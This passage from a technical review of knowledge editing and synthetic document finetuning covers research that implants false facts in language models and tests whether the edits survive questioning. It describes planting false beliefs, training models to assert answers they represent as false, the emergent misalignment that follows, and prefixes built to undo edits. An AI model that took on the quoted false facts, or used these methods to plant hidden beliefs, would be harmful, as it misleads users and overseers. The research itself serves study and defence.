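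Three tests checked whether the model used the implanted fact when nobody asked about it. One false fact was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. In the downstream tasks, the model might have to write code for a smart oven. Questions about causal implications covered topics such as heat safety rules in commercial bakeries. In the Fermi estimates, or rough calculations of an unknown quantity, the model might have to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, since hotter ovens could wear out sooner.

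Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one:

| Test | Prompting | AlphaEdit | SDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream tasks | Mostly used the false fact, except egregious ones | Rarely used it | Mostly used it, except egregious ones |
| Causal implications and Fermi estimates | Often applied it | Rarely applied it | Often applied it |
| Being told that training had taught it something false | Belief fell sharply | Belief did not hold | Belief fell slightly |
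| Criticizing a text that contained the false fact | Often rejected the fact | Belief did not hold | Usually missed the error, except in the least plausible cases |
| Four-turn debate | Often gave the fact up | Belief did not hold | Mostly kept it |

SDF succeeded on the downstream tasks even though they look nothing like its training documents. But the scores do not show how often a model used the false fact across all its responses, because the researchers told the judge to call a downstream response ambiguous when in doubt and then excluded ambiguous responses. In the Fermi estimates, the judge looked for specific false claims, not for a change in the final figure. In one example, an SDF model and a prompted model both cited an invented theory about stock traders when estimating the tuition revenue of certain graduate programs. The SDF model's total was $66 million. The prompted model's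 was $23 million, about the same as that of the edited model, which did not use the theory.

### Implanted facts under pressure

Prompting and SDF produced similar results until the model had a reason to doubt the implanted fact. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected a constitutional amendment that would have removed protections for abortion rights. In the implanted version, it passed by 52% to 48%. Slocum and colleagues told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In the published examples, the prompted model then replied that the amendment had failed. When asked to criticize a text containing the false result, it also gave the share of voters who had rejected the amendment, 59%, so prompting had only suppressed the true fact.

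The edited model also gave the true result when told about the fine-tuning, but AlphaEdit rarely implanted these stories well, so the edit may never have worked. The SDF model still answered that the amendment had passed. Outside the egregious class, SDF models usually kept giving the false answer, even when the researchers asked in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean, although all the training documents were in English.

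The debate was a weaker test than it sounds. A second language model had four turns to point out contradictions and persuade the first that the fact was false. In the Kansas debate, it mostly argued that such a narrow vote could not have had immediate legal effects. A narrow vote can change the law, so this was a poor argument that gave a model with a well-founded belief no reason to give in.

Evidence was more effective than argument at changing the models' answers. When a simulated web search returned a full account of the true facts, SDF models often switched to the true answer. But the original model switched to the false answer about as readily when the search returned the false account. The SDF models may simply have been following a detailed source, so their switch is not evidence that the true association survived the training.

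Longer reasoning did not bring back the true facts either. Slocum and colleagues used SDF to implant six of the false facts, two from each class except the last, in Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model. They told it to think critically and look for contradictions, and varied how much it reasoned in four ways: asking for up to 30 steps, asking for increasingly rigorous analysis, telling it to think for anywhere from five seconds to a full working day, and enforcing a token budget. None of these consistently reduced the model's belief in the false facts. In one case the model considered both oven temperatures, noted that 350°F was common advice, and still chose 450°F.

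The model switched between the false and true versions in at most 10% of its chains of reasoning. Calderon and colleagues had found that reasoning often helps models recall facts they cannot state directly, so one might have expected reasoning to recover the displaced truths. Its failure to do so is some evidence that the change was deep. But the test stopped at about 1,200 tokens of reasoning because Qwen repeated itself beyond that, and a model that can use longer reasoning productively might recover more of the truths.

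Across several open model families with between one and 72 billion weights, SDF made larger models hold the six false facts at least as strongly as smaller ones. GPT-4.1 also came to hold the false facts strongly. Slocum and colleagues trained it on generated conversations because its provider did not allow training on documents. Developers have since used the approach for more than single facts. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about the principles the models should follow, which changed how the models generalized from later training.

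A model could also pass these tests by role-playing someone who believes the false fact, which in this report's terms would mean suppressing the true association. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that current measures of belief can't distinguish role-play from belief. Slocum and colleagues checked for role-play by telling an unmodified model to pretend that a false fact was true. That model passed the direct questions but, unlike the SDF model, did poorly when told to scrutinize its own reasoning. It also abandoned the false fact more often than the SDF model did when a false answer would cause real harm. The role-play critique considers the related idea that models may refuse to role-play beliefs they think are harmful, and finds that it doesn't fully hold. Slocum and colleagues' checks make deliberate pretence a less likely explanation, but they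 don't rule out pretence that persists under scrutiny and when it would cause harm.

### Facts that contradict basic knowledge

SDF worked least well on egregious facts. The model that learned the inverse cube law applied it when solving physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text stating it. The model therefore retained both the true and false laws, and used one or the other depending on the task. When the researchers showed models full descriptions of the true and false worlds side by side, the models often chose the true one for egregious facts. A probe of the model's activations could also distinguish these implanted facts from genuine knowledge.

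Plausibility predicted the results across all 24 facts. Before training, Slocum and colleagues measured the probability that the model assigned to the false option in two-choice questions. On most tests, this probability explained nearly 60% of the variation in how well the fact took hold. The model's own rating of each fact's plausibility on a ten-point scale was a weaker predictor.

Warnings that a document was false had surprisingly little effect. In some runs, every document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In others, the notice also listed the false claims. These notices weakened belief in egregious facts but hardly affected belief in the others, although the model identified the documents as untrustworthy when asked about them. The only approach that prevented belief in all classes of false facts was to train the model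 on conversations in which an instruction told it to pretend the facts were true, then remove the instruction before testing.

### Training a model to state what it does not believe

The pretence experiment raises the possibility that training can change a model's answers without changing what it represents as true. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) examined whether this has wider consequences. They studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Their data contained false answers but nothing overtly harmful.

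The researchers began with questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports rules. A model wrote wrong answers and then rewrote them three times to make them worse. Another model scored how wrong each answer was, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, the answers ranged from "Madrid" to a location floating in the Gulf of Mexico. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each level, with correct answers as a control. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst. In all four subjects, misalignment was higher when the training answers were less believable to the original model.

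After this training, different ways of examining the model gave conflicting results. When it wrote freely, its answers were about as wrong as those it had trained on. Given a choice between the true answer and one from each level of wrongness, it still gave the true answer a higher probability. A linear probe for truthfulness was worse at distinguishing the trained answers from true ones the more wrong the trained answers were. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call this disagreement "internal inconsistency" and suggest that it causes the misalignment.

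They then turned to single facts, which are closer to the case of a correction. From 20 candidates, mostly events in the news, they kept the 12 for which the probe showed that the model already held the true version. One was that the United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union in 2016. For each fact they generated answers to the same set of questions in three ways:

| Data | Instructions given to the model that wrote the answers |
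|---|---|
| True control | A description of what happened, and a statement that the model knows it to be true |
| Instructed-false | Answer incorrectly on the basis of a stated false claim, and never admit that the claim is false |
| Immersive-false | A coherent description of a world in which the false claim is true, and a statement that the model knows it to be true |

They deleted these instructions before fine-tuning, so the model saw only questions and answers. After training on either false version, it asserted the false fact. The researchers measured how much of the true association remained with a linear probe that scored statements for truthfulness:

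$$\text{surviving belief} = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{true}} - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\sigma_{\text{control}}}$$

Surviving belief is the average score of statements of the true fact minus the average score of statements of the false one, divided by the standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts. The division makes different facts comparable. For example, suppose the true statements average 1.4, the false ones average 0.4, and the standard deviation is 0.5. The surviving belief is then 2, which means the model still represents the true fact as truer than the false one. A value below zero means the model now represents the false fact as truer.

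After training on the instructed-false data, models with more surviving belief in the true fact were more misaligned. The correlation was 0.96 on questions from Betley and colleagues, who first described emergent misalignment, and 0.77 on a set from the UK AI Security Institute. Immersive-false data usually pushed the surviving belief below zero. It caused less misalignment than instructed-false data for all 12 facts on the Betley questions and for 11 on the institute's set, where the two kinds of data caused equal misalignment for a fact about mitochondria. For some facts, including one about the writer Jon Fosse's Nobel Prize, the difference was close to zero.

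Screening the data beforehand would not have revealed the problem. Two automatic filters flagged at most about 2% of the answers in any false-fact dataset, but 76% to 99% of the answers in datasets of bad medical or financial advice. Measuring personality traits such as dishonesty in the model's activations showed that the data was false, but did not reliably show which version would cause more misalignment.

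The fact about Pluto doesn't fit the pattern, because its model was more misaligned than expected from its surviving belief. When Villegas-Suarez and colleagues report the correlation of 0.96 a second time, beside one of 0.80 for the immersive data, they exclude Pluto, so they probably excluded it the first time too. Leaving out an exception after seeing the results makes a correlation look stronger than it is. The sample is also small. By a standard calculation, a correlation of 0.77 across a dozen facts is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9.

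A correlation also doesn't show that surviving belief causes misalignment. If a model firmly believes a fact, such as which ocean is the largest, more of that belief may survive, but denying the fact may also require stranger answers, and those answers could cause the misalignment. Comparing instructed-false with immersive-false data avoids part of this problem because the fact stays the same. But a model told to deceive may write differently from one given a story to follow. A simple classifier that counted words could distinguish the two kinds of answer with 89% accuracy, though only 60% on a fact absent from its training. On seven facts the researchers examined more closely, the activations also showed more sycophancy for instructed-false answers. The style of the answers could therefore affect both belief and misalignment.

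At the same level of surviving belief, immersive-false data also tended to cause less misalignment, so surviving belief can't be the only factor. In the four subjects, the trained answers became harder for the probe to distinguish from true ones as misalignment increased, but with single facts, the probe separated true from false more clearly as misalignment increased. It is hard to explain both results if the probe measures belief and surviving belief causes misalignment. A better test would be to keep the training text fixed, change the model's surviving belief by some other means, and check whether misalignment changed too.

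### What this means for correcting a real error

These experiments suggest that it is better to teach a correction as part of a coherent account of the world than just as an answer to repeat. For Australia's capital, the universe context would explain that Canberra was a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne, and that parliament and most embassies are there. A real correction has an advantage over the experiments because its supporting details can be true and so should agree with each other and with much of what the model has already learned. The documents should state the right answer clearly, vary in type and purpose, and include situations in which someone uses the fact without discussing it.

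If a warning at the top of a document doesn't stop the model from learning a plausible false claim, a thousand articles denying that Sydney is the capital might strengthen the link between Sydney and "capital" that they are meant to weaken. Slocum and colleagues did not test denials within the text, which may work better than warnings. They found that their documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web text, and that asking a model about its surprising beliefs often revealed the implanted fact. Documents that refer to Canberra as the capital without comment avoid both problems.

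Before preparing thousands of documents, a developer can compare the probabilities the model gives "Canberra" and "Sydney" in two-choice questions. If the model already gives "Canberra" a reasonable probability, the correction will probably need fewer documents. If the probability is almost zero, it will probably need more, and the developer should check afterwards for tasks in which the model goes back to "Sydney". However, the evidence linking probability to success comes from false facts, and the link may be weaker or stronger for true ones.

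These experiments share the direction problem, because where the model already knew a fact, training replaced a true answer with a false one. For most facts outside the egregious class, the true answer still did not return when the model was challenged, so an SDF correction of an isolated error should hold at least as well. SDF's failures on egregious facts are also a poor guide to true corrections. The inverse cube law conflicts with much of the physics the model knows, while a true answer conflicts mainly with the error and any beliefs that depend on it. It is harder to judge how well corrections would hold for widespread misconceptions and errors produced by a habit.

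It is also unclear whether a true correction can cause emergent misalignment. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues argue that a model cannot distinguish a true update from a falsehood if the update contradicts what the model already holds. By that argument, teaching a model to answer "Canberra" while it still represents "Sydney" as true could have effects similar to teaching it a falsehood. But their true controls were trained on facts the model already held, so none of their models had to replace an error with the truth. They also used question-and-answer pairs and did not test SDF, so their immersive-false data is only a rough stand-in for varied documents.

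To test a true correction, a developer could start from a verified error and train two copies of the model, one on varied documents and the other on short answers that assert the right fact. The developer would then use the surviving-belief formula to compare the old error, "Sydney", with the correction. A positive value would mean that the model still represented "Sydney" as the truer answer. The developer should also test both copies and the original model for misalignment, using unrelated questions.

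## Testing whether the old answer comes back under questioning

Researchers usually judge an edit by three scores. Efficacy is the share of edited facts for which the model gives the new answer to the original question. Generalization is the same share for rewordings of that question. Locality, also called specificity, is the share of questions about other facts whose answers stay the same. Strict versions require the model to output the right answer, while looser ones, like CounterFact's, only compare two probabilities:

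$$\text{efficacy} = \frac{\text{edited facts for which } P(o^* \mid x) > P(o \mid x)}{\text{all edited facts}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $o^*$ the new answer and $o$ the old one.

A model whose error is only suppressed can pass all three tests, because none of them includes a prompt that mentions the old answer. The patched model in the invented example has a logit of 10 for "Canberra" and 6 for "Sydney". It answers "Canberra" to the original question and to rewordings, and it still says that New Zealand's capital is Wellington. A user might then write, "I'm flying to Sydney on Monday. The capital of Australia is". If mentioning Sydney adds 5 points to the logit for "Sydney", that answer leads by 11 to 10 and has a probability of 73%.

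### Superficial editing

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to ordinary prompts but returns to the old one when certain text comes first:

$$f'(x) = o^* \quad \text{but} \quad f'(a \oplus x) = o$$

Here $f'$ is the edited model, $a$ is the added text, or prefix, and $\oplus$ joins the prefix to the prompt. There were three kinds of prefix. If an edit changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, the first kind is a summary of Wikipedia's article on French, up to three sentences long. The second repeats the word "French" several times, and the third asks, "Is French the language of Danielle Darrieux?" The usual prompt, "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", follows the prefix.

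Two scores measure how often the old answer returns:

$$\text{OM} = \mathbb{E}\big[f'(a \oplus x) = o\big], \qquad \text{OP} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(o \mid a \oplus x) > P(o^* \mid a \oplus x)\big]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the share of test prompts that meet the condition in brackets. OM requires the model to output the old answer, while OP only requires the old answer to be more probable than the new one.

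Xie and colleagues tested seven methods on Llama 3 8B and on Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion weights, though the results for the largest model leave out MEND. The methods were fine-tuning, ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, a variant of ROME called r-ROME, a relative of MEMIT called PMET, and MEND, which trains a second network to compute the weight changes. On Llama 3 with facts from CounterFact, every method had an efficacy of at least 94.9%, and AlphaEdit's was 100%. The OM scores were:

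| Method | Summary of the old answer | Old answer repeated | Question naming the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49.5% | 30.7% | 29.1% |
| MEND | 35.2% | 34.5% | 33.7% |
| ROME | 55.0% | 61.7% | 38.4% |
| r-ROME | 55.0% | 64.4% | 40.5% |
| MEMIT | 52.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
| PMET | 70.3% | 66.7% | 39.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5% | 68.2% | 34.5% |

The ranking of methods depended on the model. After editing with MEMIT, the smaller Qwen model returned the old answer in 31–37% of CounterFact cases, and the larger one did so in 66–79%. OM and OP could also differ widely. When the larger Qwen model was edited with MEMIT on ZsRE facts and given the summary prefix, it preferred the old answer to the new one in 95% of cases (OP) but output the old answer in only 32% (OM).

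These rates don't estimate how often edited facts revert in general, because Xie and colleagues built the test from prompts that had already worked. They edited facts separately with ROME, MEMIT and MEND, tried the prefixes, and kept the prompts that brought back the old answer with at least one of these methods. AlphaEdit wasn't used to select the prompts, but it was tested only on those that were kept. Its 72.5% would correspond to under 4% of the original set if 5% of all prompts had passed the filter, and to 36% if half had.

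The filter also shows that a question that brings back the old answer after one kind of edit often fails to do so after another. On Llama 3, the OM scores of ROME, MEMIT and MEND for the question prefix add up to 109%. If every prompt brought back the old answer after at least one of the three edits, then at most about 9% did so after more than one. A fixed list of difficult prompts could therefore make one method look safer than it is.

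The model had originally answered correctly on every edited fact, so these edits, too, replaced correct answers rather than errors. An isolated error might return less often than those correct answers did.

### Tracing the old answer to later attention

To find out how a prefix restores the old answer, Xie and colleagues ran edited models on the same prompt with and without the prefix. They copied single vectors from the run with the prefix into the run without it. Copying vectors from early layers, at the last token of the subject's name, made the new answer less likely. Copying vectors from late layers, at the last token of the prompt, made the old answer more likely than the new one.

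In the logit lens analysis, the prefix weakened the new answer at the subject's name, for example in layers 5 to 15 of Llama 3, but the old answer still ranked below it there. The prefix seems to interfere with the edit at the subject's name without restoring the old answer. The old answer gained most in the output of a few attention layers near the top of the model. Holmov and colleagues used overattention to explain how edits succeed, whereas here later attention helps to undo them.

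When the researchers set the output of selected late attention layers to zero, the copied vectors no longer made the old answer more probable than the new one. In a narrower test, they zeroed only the attention heads whose output, read through the logit lens, gave the old answer a probability above 10%. In Llama 3 edited with ROME, this lowered the old answer's final probability from 57.2% to 35.6% and raised the new answer's from 16.5% to 20.7%. The old answer was still more probable, so these heads explain only part of the reversion.

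Xie and colleagues then looked inside the heads with singular value decomposition, which Youssef and colleagues had used on edited MLP matrices. It expresses a head's output as a weighted sum of fixed directions, called left singular vectors:

$$W_O x = \sum_i \lambda_i u_i$$

$W_O$ is the head's output matrix, each $u_i$ is a direction, and the weight $\lambda_i$ depends on the input $x$. For each head, Xie and colleagues picked the 5% of directions that contributed most to the old answer. In one head, these directions alone put the old answer among the top five tokens in 64% of cases, compared with 5% for the new answer. This gap is less impressive because they chose the directions for their contribution to the old answer. Removing the directions while the model ran is a better test, and it lowered the old answer's probability from 61.4% to 52.8%. Removing 10% of the directions lowered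 it to 48.6%. They did not compare this with removing random directions.

They found a similar pattern in unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge from a model. They trained Llama 3.2 3B to assign lower probability to what it knew about chosen subjects, then kept only questions it declined to answer. A search algorithm looked for a string of tokens that would bring the old answer back when added to the question, and it succeeded in 50 cases covering 26 subjects. Late attention heads again pushed the output toward the old answer, and removing the top 5% of their directions lowered that answer's probability from 54.0% to 35.1%. These cases also come from a filtered set, so they don't show how often unlearning fails.

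### Copying or recall

In the editing experiments, all three prefixes name the old answer. A model that had lost every link between Darrieux and French might still output "French" after reading it several times, because attention heads can copy words from the prompt. Finding heads that promote "French" doesn't rule out copying, since a copying head would promote it too.

A prefix that repeats a different wrong answer of the same kind would help separate copying from recall. For the corrected Australian fact, testers could compare "Sydney Sydney Sydney. The capital of Australia is" with the same prompt naming Melbourne. If the Sydney prompt produces "Sydney" in 60% of trials and the Melbourne prompt produces "Melbourne" in 55%, copying can explain most of the reversion. If the Melbourne prompt produces "Melbourne" in only 10%, much of the difference probably comes from a surviving association,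 although Sydney's greater fame may contribute. If the Melbourne prompt produces "Sydney", the model cannot have copied that answer from the prompt.

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, ran an experiment close to this one, and they edited towards the dataset's correct answers. They used 1,000 ZsRE questions on which Llama 3 8B held firmly to a different answer. For example, it named "Aubert" as the discoverer of the asteroid 14 Irene, and the edit taught it the right name, John Russell Hind. After editing, they asked the model to choose between its old answer and the right one, sometimes after showing it a short passage. Besides AlphaEdit, they tested RLEdit and UltraEdit, two newer methods designed for long series of edits. The table gives the share of questions for which the model chose the right answer:

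| Passage shown first | Unedited model | AlphaEdit | RLEdit | UltraEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7% | 79.4% | 41.9% | 37.3% |
| Supports the right answer | 88.5% | 93.5% | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| Supports the old answer | 14.0% | 5.9% | 15.9% | 14.5% |
| Supports a third answer | 31.5% | 53.6% | 36.6% | 30.1% |

When the model wrote freely, it gave the right answer to 72.5% of the questions after RLEdit and 58.5% after UltraEdit, in both cases far more than when it had to choose between answers. Gu and colleagues call this gap "surface compliance". The gap wasn't visible in the answers' probabilities. After RLEdit, the right answer's log-probability exceeded the old answer's by 8.2 on average, a factor of about 3,500. AlphaEdit had no such gap overall, with 78.0% right in free writing and 79.4% when choosing.

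But a passage supporting the old answer reduced AlphaEdit's score to 5.9%, below the unedited model's score. A passage supporting a third answer reduced it to 53.6%. Copying cannot explain that second drop, because the third answer was not among the options. The edited model may still have preferred the old answer, or the passage may have distracted it, since an irrelevant passage cut the unedited model's score from 33.7% to 17.6%. Some of the edits also did not correct an error, because the unedited model already answered 18% of the questions correctly when it wrote freely.

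*The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (Baser, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence against copying. The researchers trained one prefix, made of 16 vectors instead of words, to bring back the original answers to 1,000 edited facts. They then placed it before prompts about 1,000 other edited facts, leaving the edited weights unchanged. Because the prefix was the same for every prompt, it could not supply each fact's old answer. Across three models and five editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, it restored the original model's top token for 80% of the second set of facts. A version made of ordinary text tokens, which a user could type, restored 49%.

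The same prefixes also helped unedited models recall facts. Their average accuracy, as graded by a language model, rose from 35.8% to 55.1%. The prefixes therefore do more than cancel edits, and they may work partly by making a model more likely to state well-supported truths. CounterFact's edits replace truths with falsehoods, so a prefix that worked this way would tend to bring back the old answers. After a real correction, it might favor the new answer instead. Testing this would require training a prefix on corrected errors.

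### Negation and fact-checking

A correction can also fail by making the model give the new answer where it doesn't belong. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, October 2025) tests for this with pairs of opposite statements. The researchers applied nine editing methods to Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, making 2,000 edits per dataset in batches of 100. For example, they edited in either "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" or the same sentence with "is not", then asked the model to complete both forms. A model that learned the meaning of the edit should answer "English" only when the edit and the prompt both use "is" or both use "is not".

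For AlphaEdit on Llama 3, the model produced the edited word this often:

| Dataset | Edit "is", prompt "is" | Edit "is", prompt "is not" | Edit "is not", prompt "is not" | Edit "is not", prompt "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6% | 73.1% | 96.0% | 83.0% |
| ZsRE | 94.2% | 87.5% | 93.6% | 86.8% |
| MQuAKE | 91.4% | 53.4% | 89.8% | 73.2% |
| WikiCounterfact | 65.4% | 4.2% | 64.2% | 36.2% |

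In the first three datasets, a model that had just learned that Darrieux's language was *not* English usually then gave English as the answer. Liu and colleagues compare editing to adversarial attacks, in which a tiny, meaningless change to an image makes a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. In their view, the edit links "Darrieux" directly to "English", so the words in between have little effect.

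This is plausible given how these methods work. They change an MLP's output at the last token of the subject's name. A language model processes text from left to right, so in "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" it processes the name before "not". The edited MLP's output at the name is therefore the same with or without the negation, and only the processing of later tokens can take the negation into account.

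Liu and colleagues say that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets, but the WikiCounterfact results contradict this. After an ordinary edit, the negated prompt produced the edited word only 4–8% of the time on Llama 3 and 2–15% on Qwen. The experiment also lacks a baseline from unedited models. An unedited model might already complete "is not" with "French", so the trouble with negation may have begun before the edit. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that unedited models also misjudge negated statements, and that using AlphaEdit to teach them negated facts did not solve the problem.

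In a second test, the researchers asked the edited model whether the edited statement was true or false. They excluded cases where the model gave no verdict before the edit or said "true" both before and after it. With AlphaEdit on CounterFact, Llama 3 produced the new answer for 95.6% of direct prompts but judged the statement true in 76.5% of cases. Qwen's figures were 86.0% and 31.2%. Llama 3 showed no drop on WikiCounterfact, where it scored 65.4% and 65.8%. A model that completes a sentence with "English" and then calls the completed sentence false has not generally adopted the new fact. But CounterFact's edits are false, so the "false" answers may come from true knowledge that would support a real correction.

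Both tests are better at exposing a shallow edit than at confirming a deep one. Liu and colleagues caution that passing them doesn't guarantee that an edit is based on meaning.

### A question set for one corrected fact

Someone who has corrected "Sydney" to "Canberra" can combine these tests. The same questions should also go to the uncorrected model.

| Type | Example | Failure | What the failure suggests |
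|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Which city is Australia's capital?" | "Sydney" | The correction depends on particular wording |
| Negation | "The capital of Australia is not" | "Canberra" | The correction links Australia to Canberra whatever the sentence means |
| True or false | "True or false: Sydney is the capital of Australia" | "True" | The model still accepts the old answer, or tends to agree |
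| Old answer mentioned | "I'm flying to Sydney on Monday. What is Australia's capital?" | "Sydney" | The old association survives, or the model is copying |
| Direct challenge | "Are you sure?" | "Sydney" | The correction suppressed the old association without removing it |

"Sydney" is a correct completion of the negation question, "The capital of Australia is not", so scorers should not count it as evidence that the old answer has come back.

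For the true-or-false question, testers should ask about each city separately. "True" for Canberra and "false" for Sydney is a pass, and the opposite answers are a clear reversion. "True" for both could mean that the two associations coexist or that the model agrees with most statements. Adding a third statement, that Melbourne is the capital, helps distinguish these cases, because a model that agrees with most statements would accept it too.

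Melbourne is also the control for the fourth question. If the model answers "Melbourne" after a mention of Melbourne about as often as it answers "Sydney" after a mention of Sydney, the mention itself probably causes both answers.

The first challenge should not name a city. If the model returns to "Sydney" after "Are you sure?", that answer is more likely to come from the weights, because the user didn't supply it. If the model returns to "Sydney" only after "I think it's Sydney", it may be deferring to the user, so testers should compare its response to "I think it's Melbourne". A model that resists both unsupported claims might still change its answer when given a longer argument or a detailed false source.

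Testers should read each reply to the end. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) defines "epistemic dissonance" as a failure in which an edited model states the new answer, then denies it and never returns to it. A program that only searches for "Canberra" would accept the reply "The capital is Canberra. Actually, Canberra is not the capital; Sydney is."

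## Testing inferences and decisions that depend on the fact

Every question in the Canberra set is about the corrected fact itself. People also use facts to work out other things, and a correction should fix any conclusions that depended on the error.

Suppose, in an invented family, a model holds that Anna's mother is Maria, a teacher. Her mother is really Elena, a doctor, who also has a son called Ben. Correcting the mother should change what the model answers about Anna's siblings and about her mother's profession, but not about Anna's date of birth. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call the changes that an edit requires elsewhere its ripple effects. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has about 5,000 edits and tests six things:

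| What RippleEdits tests | Example from Anna's family |
|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Elena's children include Anna |
| Facts about the new object | Anna's mother is a doctor |
| Facts that lead to the subject | If Anna founded a firm, the mother of the firm's founder is Elena |
| Other names for the subject | Elena is also the mother of Anna under her married name |
| Other objects of the same relation | Adding Ben to Anna's siblings does not remove her sister |
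| Other relations of the subject | Anna's date of birth stays the same |

In 2023, Cohen and colleagues tested three editing methods on five models. The methods changed the edited fact but often failed to change the facts that followed from it. Putting the new fact in the prompt scored best but still left many errors. Two of the three groups of edits replaced the true object of a fact with a randomly chosen false one. The third group used true facts that had only recently entered Wikidata, so those edits filled gaps in older models rather than correcting errors.

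MQuAKE, which Zhong and colleagues published the same year, concentrates on questions that require chains of two to four facts, such as "What is the profession of Anna's mother?" The editing methods of the time did poorly on it, but later systems score much higher. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) trains a model to pick the relevant facts from those it is given and reason from them, which brought Qwen2.5-7B to 90.2%. *StepKE* (2025) splits each question into steps and looks up the facts for each step in an external database. Since both systems use facts from outside the weights, their success doesn't show that the weights have lost the old association. In *CaKE* (2025), Yao, Fang and colleagues argue that editing the weights in one or a few layers doesn't properly integrate the new fact into the pathways a model uses for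 reasoning.

### Old consequences and other wrong answers

If the corrected model says Anna's mother is a teacher, its answer follows from the old fact, which is evidence that the link to Maria persists. The answer "nurse" is not evidence of that link, because neither the old fact nor the new one explains it. The model could be unaware of Elena's profession, unable to combine two facts, or damaged in some way by the edit.

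Asking which state or territory contains Australia's capital is a better test than asking whether the capital is on the coast. Answering "yes" to the coast question fits both Sydney and Melbourne. With the state or territory question, "New South Wales" points to Sydney and "Victoria" to Melbourne, while the correct answer is the Australian Capital Territory. Testers should first check that the model knows where Canberra is.

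Even an answer that follows from the old fact does not prove that the model still holds that fact, because it may have memorized "Anna's mother is a teacher" separately and never used the link to Maria. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) illustrate this problem in *Misinformation Without Triggers*. They trained small models on false capitals, then asked which currency the capital of a given country uses. A model trained to say that Chile's capital is Berlin answered "Chilean peso" when it had to give only the currency, but "Berlin" and then "Euro" when it had to name the capital first. Over 231 such questions about currencies and continents, three falsely trained models gave the answer that fitted the false capital 63 times when they named the capital first, and once when they did not. Only four of the questions passed every check that the model knew the separate facts involved, so the experiment shows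 that naming the capital first can change the answer, but not how often it does. Testers can ask dependent questions both with and without having the model state the underlying fact first.

### Retain Score and an erasure step

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *KELE*, propose that edited models fail on chains because part of the old fact is still in them. To measure the residue, they give the model the ordinary prompt for the edited fact and compare the old answer's logit with all the others:

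$$\text{Retain Score} = \frac{z_o - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $z_o$ is the logit of the old answer, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the logits of all tokens. If the logits average −2 with a standard deviation of 2, an old answer with a logit of 18 has a Retain Score of 10. Unedited GPT-J was more often right about facts with higher scores.

Zhang and colleagues edited GPT-J with ROME and, for each chained question in MQuAKE, added up the scores of all the facts they had to change. On questions with higher totals, the model gave the old answer more often and the correct answer less often. This fits their proposal, but questions that involve more edits tend to have higher totals and may be harder anyway. A fact that leaves a large residue may also be a well-known one whose consequences the model has memorized separately.

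Removing the residue and watching the answers is a better test. KELE, their editing method, adds an erasure term to the loss that ROME minimizes when it searches for a new value:

$$\mathcal{L}_e = \max(0,\ z_o - z_{[k]})$$

Here $z_{[k]}$ is the $k$-th highest logit. With $k = 3$, the paper's setting, the term lowers the old answer's logit until it no longer exceeds the third-highest logit, and then has no further effect. The table gives results on 3,000 MQuAKE questions, averaged over three prompt styles. The last column is the remainder after subtracting the other two.

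| Model and edit | Consequence of the new fact | Consequence of the old fact | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 5.5% | 35.2% | 59.3% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 14.6% | 18.4% | 67.0% |
| GPT-J, KELE | 16.4% | 13.3% | 70.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, unedited | 7.7% | 48.4% | 43.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, ROME | 14.0% | 37.3% | 48.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 17.1% | 33.8% | 49.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, KELE | 19.0% | 27.4% | 53.6% |

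Compared with ROME, the erasure step lowered the share of answers that followed from the old fact by 5.1 points in GPT-J and 9.8 in Llama. Suppressing the old answer to the simple question therefore made it return less often in chained questions, which supports the proposal. But right answers rose by only 1.8 and 5.0 points. The rest of the difference went to answers that fitted neither fact, which were already the largest group after ROME. When Zhang and colleagues erased more strongly, answers that followed from the old fact kept falling while right answers leveled off or declined. Residue of the old fact explains some of the failures on chained questions, but these two older models were also bad at such questions to begin with.

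The Retain Score fell further after KELE than after ROME. This is weak evidence that KELE overwrote the old fact, because KELE's loss acts directly on the logit that the score measures, and an edited layer can lower that logit without changing what other layers contribute. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that erasure may also weaken other links between the subject and the old object. Suppressing "Sydney" as Australia's capital, for example, might make the model worse at naming Australia's largest city. On CounterFact, KELE disturbed similar subjects about as little as ROME did, but those questions would not reveal damage to other facts about the edited subject.

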